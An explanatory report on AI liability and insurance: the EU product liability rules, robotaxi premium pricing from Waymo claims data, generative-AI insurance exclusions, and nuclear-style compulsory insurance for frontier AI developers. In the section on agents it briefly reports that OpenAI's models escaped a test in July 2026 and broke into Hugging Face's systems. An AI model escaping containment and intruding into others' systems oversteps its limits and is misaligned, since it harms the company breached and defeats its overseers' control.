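| Who has to prove that the defect caused the injury? | The patient | The patient, unless the court presumes it |
| Can the manufacturer argue that the defect arose after the sale? | Yes | Not if its own update caused the defect |

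The burden of proof shifts only in certain circumstances. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the robot failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Once the patient establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

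Even after disclosure, the technology may be so complex that the patient would find it excessively difficult to prove her case. She then only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court presumes that defect or link, and the manufacturer has to disprove it. She does not have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is excessively difficult.

This could decide the case if, for example, the evidence makes it 60% likely that the update caused the injury. Many national courts require a much higher probability, so the claimant would lose there under the old rules. Under the new rules, 60% would probably be enough for a presumption, and the manufacturer would need good evidence to rebut it.

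The change also affects whether she sues. If her experts cost €150,000 and she has a 30% chance of winning, the claim is worth €120,000 on average, so she doesn't sue. If the new rules raise her chance to 60%, the claim is worth €240,000 and she sues. The manufacturer's chance of paying for the harm, q in the basic accident model, rises from zero to 60%.

Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, doubted that shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer would solve the problem. They argued that a manufacturer understands its own data best and could select whatever supports its case, and that the victim would be no better able to respond than before. The directive partly meets this objection because a court can order the manufacturer to disclose unfavourable records too and to present them in an understandable form, but the victim still has to pay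 someone to interpret them.

### Defences and national choices

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never released the product or that the defect resulted from complying with the law. A component supplier can also avoid liability if the design of the whole product or the instructions the supplier received caused the defect.

The most contested defence covers development risks, meaning defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge available. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, even if the company did not have it. This can also include knowledge gained after the sale, while the product was still within the manufacturer's control. If, in January 2028, researchers published a way to detect the robot's tracking fault, the manufacturer probably could not rely on the fact that nobody knew how to detect it in 2027.

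It is unclear how this defence applies to machine learning. The manufacturer might argue that nobody could have predicted this particular movement, and the patient might reply that everyone knows neural networks make strange mistakes. The result may depend on how specifically the court describes the defect.

Member states can abolish the development-risk defence for particular kinds of product, or keep existing laws that exclude it. Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). National law also decides how much victims receive for pain and suffering. On most other matters, national rules cannot be stricter or more lenient than the directive. The Finnish and Swedish proposals nevertheless seem to make the presumptions easier to obtain, and courts may have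 to decide whether that is allowed. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences could lead claimants to sue in whichever country's rules favour them.

The 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many look likely to be late. Reed Smith found that by about August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government still had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

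A victim in a country that has missed the deadline for writing the directive into national law generally cannot use the directive directly against a company. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the delay.

### How the AI Act could help prove a defect

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before and after they reach the market. Its duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, checking training data, keeping technical documentation, recording events automatically and allowing human oversight. If a manufacturer breaches one of these duties and the duty was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, a court can presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the product lacks legally required logging.

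A manufacturer that complies with the Act can still be held liable. A court takes safety rules into account, but it can find a product defective even if the product meets all of them. In the United States, by contrast, premarket approval would block most claims against the robot's design.

Authorities began enforcing parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from the same date, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The patient injured in spring 2028 therefore could not rely on the duties for regulated products, although she could still rely on breaches of existing medical device rules.

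The delay also weakens the disclosure rule. A company has to disclose only the evidence it has, so until the logging duty applies, the manufacturer of an unreliable robot may prefer to keep few records unless another law requires more. The high-risk duties will generally not cover systems released before the new dates unless their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason not to change older designs.

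### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims under national law, including claims against organisations that use AI and claims for losses that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, even before a lawsuit began. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed that this fault led to the AI's harmful output.

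Suppose the hospital had let an untrained surgeon use the robot. The patient could sue the hospital for negligence, but she might struggle to prove that training would have changed what the robot did. The proposal would have let a court presume that link if it was reasonably likely. The directive the EU did adopt helps her only against the manufacturer and others who supplied the product.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. The Commission was also trying to simplify its digital rules at the time, and industry groups had argued that the new product liability directive made a second law unnecessary.

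Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate, including over harm done during testing (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Product liability may not cover such harm, because a company can defend itself by showing that it had not yet placed the product on the market or put it into service. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring back AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

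### What developers are expected to do

The visible response so far is mostly legal advice. Covington (2025) expects more claims, mainly because the rules cover more products and more kinds of damage. Reed Smith advises companies to decide who is responsible for safety updates, record how long they will support each product, and make sure they can find and explain their test results. It also tells them to check whether their insurance covers software, lost data and psychological injury. None of this shows that companies have changed their products. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) notes that court decisions will take some time to clarify the rules.

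The rules seem likely to lead companies that trust their products to keep better logs. A log showing that the surgeon overrode the robot could defeat the patient's claim, while a manufacturer without one may be unable to rebut a presumption. The effect on internal documents is harder to predict. Companies need records to defend themselves, but Reed Smith warns that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure. Some employees may therefore avoid writing down safety concerns.

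Companies might also withhold products from Europe to avoid liability. Apple delayed AI features there in 2024 and blamed competition law. Meta held back a model that could process images, mainly because of what it called uncertainty over data protection. Neither blamed product liability. A company that earns €50m a year in Europe is unlikely to leave to avoid €2m in expected claims. A supplier is more likely to withdraw when it has little revenue at stake, as DuPont had with implants.

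### Making one party answerable from the start

Industry's general objection is that strict liability makes innovation more expensive and uncertain, especially for small software companies. The directive makes some concessions, such as the development-risk defence. A manufacturer can also agree not to recover damages from a small company whose software it uses, though victims can still sue that company. Stanciuc quotes a blunter reply from a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." This is a fair answer for plainly dangerous products, but not for a new product that is safer overall and still causes some injuries.

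Bertolini and Riccaboni offer a better reply. They argue that uncertainty about who pays can itself delay innovation, and they illustrate this with automated cars. In their model, the user's expected liability is

U + E·(P + I)

Here U is the user's proper share of the harm, P is the producer's and I is the road infrastructure operator's. E measures how badly the legal system works, from 0 if the user can pass on everyone else's share without cost to 1 if the user can pass on none of it. Suppose a car causes €1,000 of expected harm a year, of which €200 is the user's share. If E is 0, the user pays €200. If E is 0.75, the user pays €800 and has much less reason to buy the car, even if it is safe.

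One proposed remedy, called a risk-management approach, is to decide in advance that one party will compensate victims under all conditions, without proof of fault or a defect. This would be the party best able to reduce the risk and insure against it, and it could then recover money from others through contracts or lawsuits.

Who is liable also affects how automated cars are designed. Owners who always pay for damage will want to decide when the car drives itself, whereas a manufacturer that always pays will prefer to remove the human controls so that it doesn't pay for users' mistakes. Bertolini and Riccaboni expect manufacturer liability to bring fully automated cars to market sooner.

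The obvious problem with manufacturer liability is that it gives users less reason to be careful. Bertolini and Riccaboni would punish reckless users through fines or criminal law, and let manufacturers charge riskier users more. They rely mainly on safety regulation, not liability, to make companies invest in safety. This weakens their argument, since regulators often know less about a product than its manufacturer does.

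Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, give a reason to doubt that the choice of rule matters so much. They model a monopoly that sells robots with an autonomous mode and a human-driven mode. In their model, manufacturers and users take the right amount of care under any mix of strict liability and negligence, but research spending can be too high or too low, and no mix is always best. However, the model assumes that courts can see which mode was appropriate and how careful everyone was. Bertolini and Riccaboni base their case on courts finding such things slow and expensive to establish, which seems closer to the truth for AI.

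The EU directive matches only part of that proposal. The injured patient can claim full compensation from the robot's manufacturer, even if another company's defective component caused the injury, and the companies can then divide the cost between them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the robot's importer. But a defect must still be proved or presumed, so she gets no compensation under the directive if nobody can trace the accident to one.

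## How insurers price robotaxis and exclude generative AI

A robotaxi company can buy liability insurance at a price that depends on how far its cars drive and how often people claim against it. A company that uses generative AI, software that produces text, images or code, may no longer be insured against the risks of using it. In the basic accident model, insurance preserves the incentive to be careful only if the premium rises and falls with the risk. Robotaxi insurers can come fairly close to setting premiums this way, but most insurers of generative AI have barely started.

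### From miles and claims to a premium

An insurer calculates the expected cost of claims per mile by multiplying how often claims occur, usually measured per million miles, by the average cost of a claim. It then adds an amount for expenses, profit and the risk of an unusually bad year.

Robotaxi fleets have so few claims that luck can distort the frequency. Actuaries therefore combine a city's own record with a wider average:

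estimated frequency = Z × city's frequency + (1 − Z) × average frequency, where Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the number of miles the fleet has driven in the city, and K is a number of miles that the actuary estimates from the data. K is smaller when cities really differ from one another. As w grows, Z approaches 1 and the city's own record counts for more.

Suppose a company has driven 10m miles in a new city and had three injury claims there, or 0.3 per million miles, compared with an average of 0.1. If K is 30m miles, Z is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.15 claims per million miles. With an average injury claim of $200,000, injuries cost 3 cents a mile. Property damage adds 1 cent, and the insurer adds 50% to the total for expenses and risk. The premium is 6 cents a mile, or $600,000 for the next 10m miles.

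This gives the company only part of the incentive it would have without insurance. If better software had prevented one of the three claims, the insurer would have saved $200,000, but the next year's premium would have fallen by only $75,000. The insurer could restore more of the incentive by judging the software directly, which is much harder than counting claims.

Software updates make even the counting less useful. If the company replaces its software and the insurer counts only the 2m miles driven since, Z falls to about 6%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) adapts the standard method to this problem by giving each software version its own effect on risk. The model also gives more weight to data from cities with similar roads and traffic, since downtown Phoenix may resemble downtown Austin more than its own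 suburbs.

Jang tested the approach on 648 Waymo crashes over about 116m miles in four metropolitan areas. It gave each city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46. Combining the cities predicted crashes much better than treating each one separately. But it would take about 12 cities to detect the benefit of matching similar ones, so for now an insurer pricing a launch in Boston has to rely heavily on judgement.

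### The Swiss Re and Waymo studies

The best evidence on robotaxi claims comes from two studies Waymo produced with Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). Swiss Re supplied the data on human drivers, but the studies are not independent of Waymo.

*Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against private cars from the same postcodes. Waymo's cars had driven 3.8m miles without a human driver. The human baseline came from over 600,000 claims and 125bn miles between 2016 and 2021, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, 76% fewer than the 3.26 for human drivers, and no injury claims.

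The "100%" reduction in injuries was weak evidence. The later study implies that human drivers have about one injury claim per million miles, or about four over this distance. A fleet that averaged only a quarter fewer injury claims would still have none over this distance about 5% of the time.

The second study, from 2024, covered 25.3m miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Jang reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Compared with people driving newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These results are much stronger than the first study's because human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims. Even if Waymo was lucky and would more typically have had seven, that is still over 70% fewer.

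*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that the first study had to estimate how far people drove, and the estimate may be inaccurate. If they drove 20% further than Swiss Re estimated, the reduction in property damage claims would be 71% instead of 76%, which would not change the conclusion. A bigger limitation is that the studies cover one company's software in four areas, so they can't justify a discount for Tesla's Cybercab.

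Waymo reported 170.7m driverless miles by the end of 2025 and passed 200m in February 2026, about eight times the distance in the second claims study. The crash reports Jang used are more recent than the claims data, but they count crashes rather than claims. They show 5.6 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.4 claims per million miles in the second study. The crash rate is probably higher because many reported crashes were minor or somebody else's fault.

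Even 200m miles are too few to price the rarest losses. If a crash led to a $100m award once every billion miles, the expected cost would rise by 10 cents a mile, which is more than the whole premium in the example. The Miami jury's verdict against Tesla shows that an award of that size is possible, but it doesn't show how often a robotaxi company should expect one.

### Prices by the mile in 2026

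Some insurers now charge less when software is driving. Lemonade, an American insurer, charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when Tesla's Full Self-Driving is on, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). A driver who normally pays 8 cents a mile and uses the system for 10,000 miles a year would save $400. This makes the system more attractive to buyers, so Tesla has a reason to keep claims low enough to justify the discount.

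Full Self-Driving is only driver assistance, despite its name, but the discount rewards people for switching it on whether or not they watch the road. Drivers may also use it mostly on easier roads, where they would have had fewer crashes anyway.

Robotaxi companies need a different kind of policy because they are responsible for both the vehicle and its driving. PYMNTS reports that Allianz Partners will supply Waymo with fleet and product liability insurance for its launches in London and Munich. Buying both from one insurer should reduce disputes about whether a driving error or a product defect caused a crash. That is useful in Britain, where the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first.

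PYMNTS counts 38 American states with liability cover rules for automated vehicles. The required minimum ranges from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5m in California. Cruise reportedly paid $8m to $12m to the woman its car dragged, which is more than even California's minimum would have covered. Waymo's parent is rich enough to pay the difference, but a start-up with only the minimum cover would be unable to pay such a claim in full.

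Insurers will also cover other machines that use AI. In November 2026, Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire planned to start selling cover for AI robots, priced about 20% above conventional industrial insurance. A factory robot can injure people in fairly familiar ways, and the insurer knows where it operates.

### What the new exclusions remove

A commercial general liability policy pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Most American insurers build these policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add one of three ISO exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

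- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and completed work.

The insurance form CG 40 47 excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-learning system or model that can create content or responses (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Before forms like this one, most policies didn't mention AI and therefore covered it by default, which lawyers call "silent AI".

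Suppose a furniture maker uses a chatbot to write assembly instructions. The instructions leave out a wall bracket, and a bookcase falls on a child. A policy that doesn't mention AI would probably pay. If the policy included the CG 35 08 exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay because the injury arose out of generative AI. The maker might reply that an employee had approved the instructions and that the bookcase was unstable anyway. A court would then have to decide how much the AI must contribute to an accident for the exclusion to apply.

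The generative AI exclusions probably matter less for robotaxis, since general liability policies usually leave vehicles to motor insurance. It is less clear how they apply to a program that sorts brain scans. Such a program doesn't write anything, but an insurer could argue that its output is a "response".

Some insurers want broader wording. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS notes that the insurer could then invoke the exclusion if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved. A business could therefore lose cover for a claim even if it had not used AI.

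More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own. A lawyer for policyholders quoted by Jergler expects the real extent of the exclusions to become clear only as businesses renew their policies.

CSIS's claim that insurance is the most important regulator of AI use in the United States is therefore premature. CSIS has a stronger case for its concern about lost cover when the harm is physical. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found that bodily injury and property damage from AI defects were among the few AI losses that ordinary policies still covered. The CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 exclusions remove that cover.

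### Who pays after an exclusion

When a policy excludes a harm, a large company has to pay for that harm out of its own funds, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. If a company has too few assets to pay damages, the exclusion mostly leaves the company's victims worse off.

Exclusions can also affect where companies use AI, because many businesses require suppliers to prove they have insurance. A hospital might decline to buy a chatbot that its policy excludes, even if the chatbot is safe. CSIS treats this mainly as a loss. But in Shavell's terms, it lowers the level of activity, which is worthwhile when the activity's expected harm exceeds its benefit.

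The developer of the underlying model may bear little of this cost. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A hospital that paid $100,000 and then lost $5m over an injury could recover at most $100,000 under that limit. The contract doesn't bind the patient, who may still be able to sue the developer, but it reduces the pressure large customers can put on developers.

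### Specialist policies

A small market has developed for insurance against some of the excluded risks. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a model fails to meet a performance level agreed in advance, such as a maximum error rate. Armilla covers underperformance, false answers and breaches of regulation, with limits of up to $25m. Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, covers lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers limits of up to $50m.

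*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that some insurers concentrate on model performance, others on intellectual property and others on deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings). A business that buys one of these policies may still have no cover for an injured customer. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not the far larger number that use a service such as ChatGPT.

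Coverage limits are also small for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle claims over pirated books. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that businesses could have cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from that market, although several co-authors come from universities and other insurers.

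AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, create further gaps in coverage. After OpenAI's models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, security specialists told businesses to check how their insurance policies define a "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover an agent's actions. ISO had already begun drafting exclusions for agents.

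### Too little data

Insurers don't agree on how much generative AI has cost them so far. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports Allianz's finding that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, yet AI is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz believes that insurers file many AI losses under other headings, such as cyber or product liability, and that the confirmed ones are a small part of the total. By contrast, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, as describing "very limited claim activity to date". Both could be right, since a small number of claims can reflect poor labelling as well as few losses.

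American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, from only about 65 to more than 700, according to a Gallagher Re report covered in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Testudo, which sells AI insurance, helped produce the report. The number of lawsuits also doesn't measure how much insurers will have to pay.

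*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) covers 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright disputes are prominent, while businesses that merely use AI barely appear. These records are a poor guide for insurers because they describe what happens to AI developers and fraud victims, whereas an insurer's typical customer is a clinic or factory that has bought an AI service.

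*Visible to the Court* (2026) compares a database of AI incidents with federal court opinions and finds that system safety failures, which make up 26% of the incidents, have no clear counterpart in the opinions. This may mean that few of these failures led to a lawsuit, or that the parties settled before a judge wrote an opinion. An insurer needs to know which, because it pays for settled claims but not for incidents that never lead to a claim.

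The size of a claim is also hard to predict. CSIS lists losses from deepfakes and false or infringing AI output that range from C$812, for a mistaken answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement. An average across such a wide range would not help insurers much in setting premiums.

Generative AI also has no good measure of exposure comparable to the miles a robotaxi drives. The same model can write a birthday poem in one company and suggest drug doses in another. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that insurers should price an agent by customer, task and the record of what it did, because the same action can cause very different losses in different settings. This would be more accurate than one price per product, but the customer would have to share those records. Old records would also quickly become less useful, since Trout and colleagues estimate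 that the length of tasks an agent can complete doubles about every four months.

### One fault, thousands of claims

Correlated claims would be a problem even if insurers had perfect data on average losses. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm in a year. It expects to pay $100m. If the accidents are independent, $130m would cover the claims in well over 99% of years.

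Now suppose that all the customers use the same model, and that the 1% is the chance of a fault in the model that harms every customer's clients. The insurer still expects to pay $100m a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10bn in the other. A premium based on average losses would be the same in both cases, but the insurer would need about 77 times as much money available to survive a bad year.

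The real market lies between these extremes, because customers use the same model in different ways and a fault will not harm all of them. Trout and colleagues say that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so insurers can't easily spread their risk across many models.

Robotaxis have a similar problem because a bad update can affect every car in a fleet. But the insurer knows which company owns the cars, crashes happen one at a time, and the company can stop the fleet after the first few. By contrast, a faulty medical answer could reach thousands of clinics before anyone noticed that the injuries were linked.

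### Do insurers act as private regulators?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often do a regulator's work. They audit customers, set conditions for cover and fund safety research, and they lose money if they misjudge a risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI and suggests that lower premiums for meeting safety standards would encourage responsible development.

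Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to reduce risk. Careful inspection is expensive, and a customer may prefer a cheaper insurer that asks fewer questions. An insurer that expects more accidents can also raise premiums instead of working to prevent the accidents.

An insurer may not fund research that would benefit the whole industry. Suppose $1m of research would reduce losses across all insurers by $5m. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $0.5m, and competition might force it to pass even that on to customers, so it would not fund the research on its own. If all the insurers shared the cost, the research would be worthwhile.

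This helps explain why the best historical examples are joint institutions. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity, and car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. These cases support Ben-Shahar and Logue's claim that insurers can improve products, but they don't show that an ordinary insurer competing for customers will do so, which Abraham and Schwarcz dispute.

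### Lessons from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest recent precedent for AI insurance. Insurers first excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate policies for them, as they are now doing with AI. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurance had largely failed to improve security. As CSIS summarises their evidence, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

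Their work with Daniel Woods found another problem with how breaches are handled. Insurers often send a customer first to a lawyer, who hires and directs the technical investigators. To keep the findings confidential in later lawsuits, lawyers may discourage written recommendations and refuse to share reports with the insurer. This protects the client, but the investigators lose control of their own inquiry and the lessons may not be shared, so the insurer can pay for a breach without learning how to prevent the next one.

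The same could easily happen with AI. If a chatbot recommended a fatal dose, the document explaining why the developer's tests had missed the error would be both the most useful one and the one a plaintiff most wanted. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. These reports would help insurers learn, but customers will resist unless the law limits how others can use them.

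CSIS thinks the failure strengthens the case for collecting incident data and checking safety claims before an AI insurance market matures. Schwarcz and Wolff similarly want regulators to require standardised incident reporting. Elsewhere in the same paper, CSIS says insurers' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, which is hard to reconcile with its account of insurers who set shallow requirements and seldom checked them.

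### Has an insurer changed how an AI system was built?

There is no clear public example of an insurer changing the design of an AI system. Lemonade's discount influences when people use Tesla's software, the ISO exclusions change who bears a loss, and state insurance requirements affect which companies can operate. Beazley, a specialist insurer, asks customers how they govern AI before it offers cover. These questions may improve how a business uses a system it has bought, but they don't go to the engineers who trained the model.

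Munich Re comes closest to showing that insurance makes AI more reliable. It insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, and a developer who wants such cover has a reason to reduce the tool's error rate. But to show that insurance improved the tool, Munich Re would need to identify a change that the developer made to get cover and would not have made for its customers anyway. A good evaluation score is not enough, because an insurer might choose to cover only the best products.

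Bargaining power may explain part of this. Waymo's parent could afford to pay ordinary claims itself, so an insurer that demanded a different sensor would risk losing the business. A start-up selling medical AI may need insurance before any hospital will buy its product, which gives the insurer much more influence. But the insurer has few claims to learn from, so it may not know which changes to ask for. Some AI researchers want compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers, which would increase insurers' bargaining power without giving them that knowledge.

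## Nuclear power's insurance system as a model for frontier AI

In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build nuclear reactors because they could not get affordable insurance against a major accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance and limits their liability for an accident. Some scholars now want compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their position is similar to that of the early utilities because insurers don't want to cover the worst accidents their products might cause.

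### How Price-Anderson pays for an accident

The amounts below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which gives figures for July 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Suppose a large reactor releases radiation that does $10bn of harm to the public.

1. The reactor's owner is liable, even if a supplier made the faulty part. After a severe release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences.
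2. Private insurance pays the first $500m. Each site must carry this much cover, which only one pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1m a year for it.
3. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the other $9.5bn equally, at $100m per reactor. They pay this only after an accident. The most they can owe is about $158m per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if the money runs short.
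4. The owners pay in instalments of at most $24.7m a year per reactor, so victims might wait four years for the last of the money.
5. If the harm exceeds the cap of about $16.3bn, Congress decides whether to pay more. The Act does not say where that money would come from.

No accident has yet led to claims large enough to draw on the shared layer. Insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs for the largest, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. They had money ready for evacuated families by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. But the litigation lasted until 2003.

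### Why reactor owners watch one another

An owner of five reactors would pay $500m towards the $10bn accident even if it happened at somebody else's plant, so sharing the cost gives each owner more reason to watch how the others run their reactors. But it also weakens each owner's own incentive to be careful, because the one that caused the accident would pay only the same $100m per reactor.

The second effect can be weak too. Suppose an inspection programme costing $2m a year would halve the yearly chance of such an accident anywhere in the industry, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The programme would save the owners a combined $4.75m a year on average, but an owner of five reactors would save only $0.25m, so no single owner would fund it.

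Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but Trout notes that the owners set up no mutual insurer (one owned by its customers) or effective system for policing one another until after Three Mile Island. They then realised that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them, and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

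The mutual and the institute reinforce each other. Owners must carry at least $1.06bn of insurance per site to cover stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and only the mutual sells it. To buy it, owners must belong to the institute, whose inspections affect their premiums. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once got two top executives of a plant owner removed by passing damaging information to the government regulator. That worked because the regulator can revoke a licence.

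Shared reputation can also work against safety. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) says critical safety incidents at American reactors have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and credits insurers with much of the decline. The regulator also became stricter after 1979 and operators gained experience, so it is hard to tell how much insurance contributed.

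### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90bn of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8bn, which leaves at least $42bn uncovered.

If such an accident had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year at a site, the uncovered part would be worth about $0.4m a year to the owner. At 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $4.2m, nearly three times the average site's insurance premium of $1.5m. The size of the subsidy therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows well.

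Supporters reply that the scheme gives victims an assured source of money. This matters because a utility without a cap would probably go bankrupt long before paying $90bn. The cap reduces victims' compensation only if the owners could have paid more than the scheme collects. But it still makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, which affects decisions about whether to build reactors.

### Trout's narrow mandate

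In his December 2025 article, Trout used the nuclear case to argue for compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes. His employer, the AI insurance company AIUC, could gain from such a rule but did not fund the research.

His argument starts from the incentives a company has before it buys insurance. Suppose a developer ought to spend $100m a year on safety, but competition limits its spending to $60m. Insurance without conditions might lead it to cut this to $50m. If the insurer's conditions instead raise spending to $80m, insurance has reduced harm despite the moral hazard. If the developer had already been spending $100m, insurance could only have made things worse.

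Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders, who can't take their business elsewhere. Managers also tend to neglect disasters they have never seen. Studies of pollution insurance give this some support. Insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, seems to have reduced harm.

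Trout finds several such distortions in frontier AI:

- Developers are racing for market share, and protection against a rare disaster wins few customers.
- Competitors benefit from a company's safety research without paying for it.
- A disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them.
- Start-up founders tend to be overconfident.

He was surprised to find that having too few assets mattered less than these. He estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20bn for one company, which Alphabet or Microsoft could pay themselves. Smaller developers might not survive such a bill.

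In the worse of two insurance mandates that Trout compares, many companies that make or use AI must carry about $100m of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes from this cover where they could, and the largest developers would use pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive is not independent of the developer and has no incentive to protect the rest of the industry.

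In the better version, only the few leading developers would have to buy insurance, with at least $2bn of cover each for named catastrophes. The policies could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, and cover from a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, would not meet the requirement. Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual insurer, which could also fund safety research that none of them would pay for alone. If they refused, the government could make insurers offer cover through a joint pool, as it did for nuclear power.

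Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and would probably not offer cover much above $500m. At those rates, $2bn of cover would cost $120m to $200m a year. If that price reflected only expected claims, insurers would be expecting a total loss every 10 to 17 years, so a large part of the price must be a charge for uncertainty. A mutual could return any surplus to its members.

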